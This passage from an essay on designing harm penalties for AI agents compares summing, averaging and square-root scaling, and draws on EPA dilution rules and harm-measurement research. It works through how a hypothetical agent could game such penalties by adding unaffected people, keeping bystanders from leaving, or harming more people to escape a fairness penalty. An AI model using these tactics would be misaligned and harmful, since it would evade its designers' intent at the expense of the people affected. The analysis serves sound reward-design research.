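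This works only because the requirement to resist dilution now covers just the changes made after bystanders are counted. If two people out of a hundred each lose 50, the penalty is 10 when the agent started with ten bystanders and 1 when it started with a hundred. The harm is the same in both cases, so the fixed divisor doesn't answer the objection that a large original group makes the penalty too small.

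### Dividing by part of the group size

A designer who wants some protection from both problems could divide the sum by *n* raised to a power *p* between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{\lambda}{n^{p}}\sum_i\ell_i$$

Dividing the sum of people's losses by *n*<sup>*p*</sup>, where *n* is the number of people, gives the sum itself when *p* is 0 and the average when *p* is 1. When *p* is ½, the divisor is the square root of *n*. If everyone loses the same amount, a building with a hundred times as many people then has a penalty ten times as large. The sum would be a hundred times as large, and the average would be the same.

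Dilution becomes slower but doesn't stop. Adding *m* unaffected agents multiplies the penalty by (*n*/(*n* + *m*))^*p*. If there are ten agents at the start, adding 90 reduces an average to a tenth of its value but reduces the square-root version (*p* = 1/2) only to 32%. Reducing that version to a tenth takes 990 added agents. For any *p* above zero, an AI that can add unaffected agents without limit can bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero.

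Suppose the designer sets λ to 0.316 for the square-root version, so that both versions give the shortcut a penalty of 10 when there are ten bystanders. The shortcut is worth 5, so the agent gains by taking it once the penalty falls below 5. If unaffected newcomers arrive without any effort by the agent, this happens after eleven of them under the average and after thirty-one under the square-root version.

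If each newcomer lowers the agent's reward by 0.01, the best group size is

$$N^{*}\approx\left(\frac{p\lambda H}{c}\right)^{1/(p+1)}$$

where *H* is the total loss and *c* is the reward lost per newcomer. With *p* = ½, this comes to about 136, so the agent adds 126 newcomers. Under the average it adds ninety. The slower rule makes it add more people because later newcomers still save it something when those under the average no longer would. Its total burden is about 4.0, compared with 1.9 under the average. That is still below 5, so it takes the shortcut.

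The compromise also reduces how much harm a newcomer can suffer and still lower the penalty. Under the average, the limit is a loss of 10. Under the square-root version, it is about 4.9 for the first newcomer, or about 2.4 each if ninety arrive together.

### Limits on mass and limits on concentration

Regulators of industrial waste have a similar problem, because adding clean water lowers the concentration of a pollutant without removing any of it. The concentration corresponds to the average loss, the mass of the pollutant to the total loss, and the clean water to unaffected agents.

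Under US rules (40 CFR 403.6(d)), a factory that discharges into public sewers may not use extra process water or any other form of dilution "as a partial or complete substitute for adequate treatment". The authority that controls its discharges may impose a mass limit if the factory is diluting, or in other cases where one is appropriate. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Streamlining the General Pretreatment Regulations for Existing and New Sources of Pollution* (2005), this mass limit applies alongside the concentration limit, and both are enforceable.

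The hazardous-waste rule, 40 CFR 268.3, which FindLaw reproduces, also forbids dilution as a substitute for adequate treatment, except for some wastes in certain wastewater treatment systems. It specifically bans adding iron filings to waste that contains lead to meet a treatment standard for lead.

A ban of this kind depends on why the factory adds the water. A designer who copied the ban would have to distinguish an agent that opens the gate for a delivery from one that opens it to dilute its penalty. A mass limit doesn't require that distinction, since the total is the same either way.

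A designer could imitate the two enforceable limits by setting the penalty to the average loss or a tenth of the total loss, whichever is larger. Both are 10 for the shortcut with ten bystanders. After ninety unaffected newcomers arrive, the average is 1 but a tenth of the total is still 10, so the penalty doesn't fall. In groups of more than ten, a tenth of the total is larger, so this penalty has the same drawbacks as a sum. In groups of fewer than ten, the average is larger and gives extra protection, but newcomers can still dilute the extra protection.

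The 2005 changes also let factories ask for a mass limit in place of a concentration limit. The authority multiplies the permitted concentration, in milligrams per litre, by the factory's average daily flow, in millions of gallons, and by a conversion factor of 8.34. At 1 milligram per litre and 100,000 gallons a day, the limit is 0.834 pounds a day. The measured flow has the same role as *n*₀ in the fixed-divisor penalty, and the factory could inflate it before the authority calculates the limit.

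The rule has safeguards against this. The factory must not have used dilution as a substitute for treatment, and its flow data must come from continuous monitoring and represent current operations. Factories whose flow varies too much don't qualify. If a factory expects its production to change by more than 20%, it must notify the authority, which reassesses the limit. A designer could similarly take *n*₀ from a record of normal occupancy, exclude anyone the agent let in, and recount only after changes the agent didn't cause.

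A factory must also save water to qualify for the replacement limit. Under a concentration limit, using less water with the same amount of pollutant raises the concentration and can put the factory in violation. The average-loss penalty has the same fault. If ninety unaffected bystanders want to go home before the agent takes the shortcut, their departure raises the agent's penalty from 1 to 10, so the agent has a reason to keep them there.

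When a factory mixes regulated wastewater with other water before treatment, EPA's combined wastestream formula adjusts the concentration limit:

$$C_T=\frac{\sum_i C_iF_i}{\sum_i F_i}\cdot\frac{F_T-F_D}{F_T}$$

*C*ᵢ and *F*ᵢ are the limit and the flow for each regulated stream, *F*_T is the total flow, and *F*_D is the flow from dilute sources such as cooling water or stormwater. If ten units of wastewater with a limit of 10 mix with ninety units of cooling water, the limit for the mixture is 10 × 10/100, or 1. The formula lowers the limit by the same factor as the cooling water lowers the concentration. Similarly, the harm penalty could be corrected by multiplying λ by ten when ninety unaffected agents join the original ten, which gives the same result as dividing the total harm by the original ten agents.

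The formula works only if someone correctly identifies the dilute streams. If the authority classified the same ninety units as unregulated instead of dilute, the limit would stay at 10. The rule lists the types of water that count as dilute and gives the authority some discretion when that water contains a significant amount of pollutant. A designer couldn't make a permanent list of unaffected agents, because which agents are unaffected depends on what the acting agent does.

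### Who bears the harm

None of the penalties in the table would change if two bystanders of the same standing swapped losses. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) argue that adding up individual harms can give the wrong answer, partly because it ignores who bears them.

They measure harm to one person as the shortfall from a default level of utility or from what another action would have achieved, whichever is lower. In their example, a waiter would normally receive a $20 tip, but the customer has only $5 in cash. If she leaves $1, the harm corresponds to the missing $4, not to $19.

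The choice of default can change the losses that are then summed or averaged. Richens and colleagues count 10% of patients as harmed by the drug that kills 20% of those who take it. Beckers and colleagues put the figure at 20% because they compare all the available treatments and take being cured as the default. They object that a baseline of no treatment implies that a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. In this case, switching from the first measure to the second doubles both the sum and the average, so it doesn't help a designer choose between summing and averaging.

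Beckers and colleagues show that summing harms can work well in some cases. In one example, a hospital could kill a healthy passer-by, Billy, and use his organs to save five patients. If the default is that everyone's current state of health continues, killing Billy harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. Minimising the sum of harms therefore protects him, whereas maximising expected utility would favour killing him.

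They also raise a question of fairness. Suppose two policies each cause 1 unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. Under one policy the victims are effectively random, while under the other they all come from a poor minority. The total harm is 1,000 and the average is 0.01 in both cases, yet most people would judge the policies differently. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), the same three researchers also argue that adding up individual harms weighted by probability isn't always appropriate.

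A related problem is that a policy certain to harm one person has the same expected total harm as one that gives each of *n* people a 1/*n* chance of the same harm. Beckers and colleagues consider an approach by Heidari and colleagues that applies a weighting function to each probability before adding up the harms. They argue that people sometimes exaggerate small risks and sometimes treat them as zero. In an example about the speed of driverless cars, they give a one-in-two-million risk a weight of zero to match how people react.

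That weighting would allow dilution if used in a penalty, even though the penalty is a sum. If the agent takes 50 from one person chosen at random among two million, each person's risk has a weight of zero, so the penalty is zero although somebody is certain to lose 50. Richens and colleagues object that it isn't clear how Beckers and colleagues choose their weights systematically.

To address unfairness between groups, Beckers and colleagues propose adding up everyone's harm and applying an extra penalty α if the average harm in a group identified in advance exceeds the average for everyone by an amount β. These groups could include every set of up to five people, which would protect small groups of victims as well as the groups usually considered in work on fairness. If every available policy triggers the extra penalty, the comparison depends on the sums alone.

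Because the proposal compares a group's average with everyone's average, newcomers can change the penalty. Suppose the two victims of the shortcut are a listed group and β is 45. With ten bystanders, the averages are 50 and 10, a gap of 40, so there is no extra penalty. Adding ninety unaffected newcomers lowers the overall average to 1 and widens the gap to 49, which triggers α and gives the agent a reason to keep unaffected agents out.

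The agent may also have a reason to harm more people. If β is 39, the shortcut triggers the extra penalty from the start. Taking 2 from each of the other eight bystanders avoids that penalty by raising the overall average to 11.6 and narrowing the gap to 38.4. The total harm rises by 16, so the agent gains if α is more than 16. Comparing the group's average with a fixed threshold would remove both incentives, but the extra penalty would then also apply to severe harms that fall equally on everyone.
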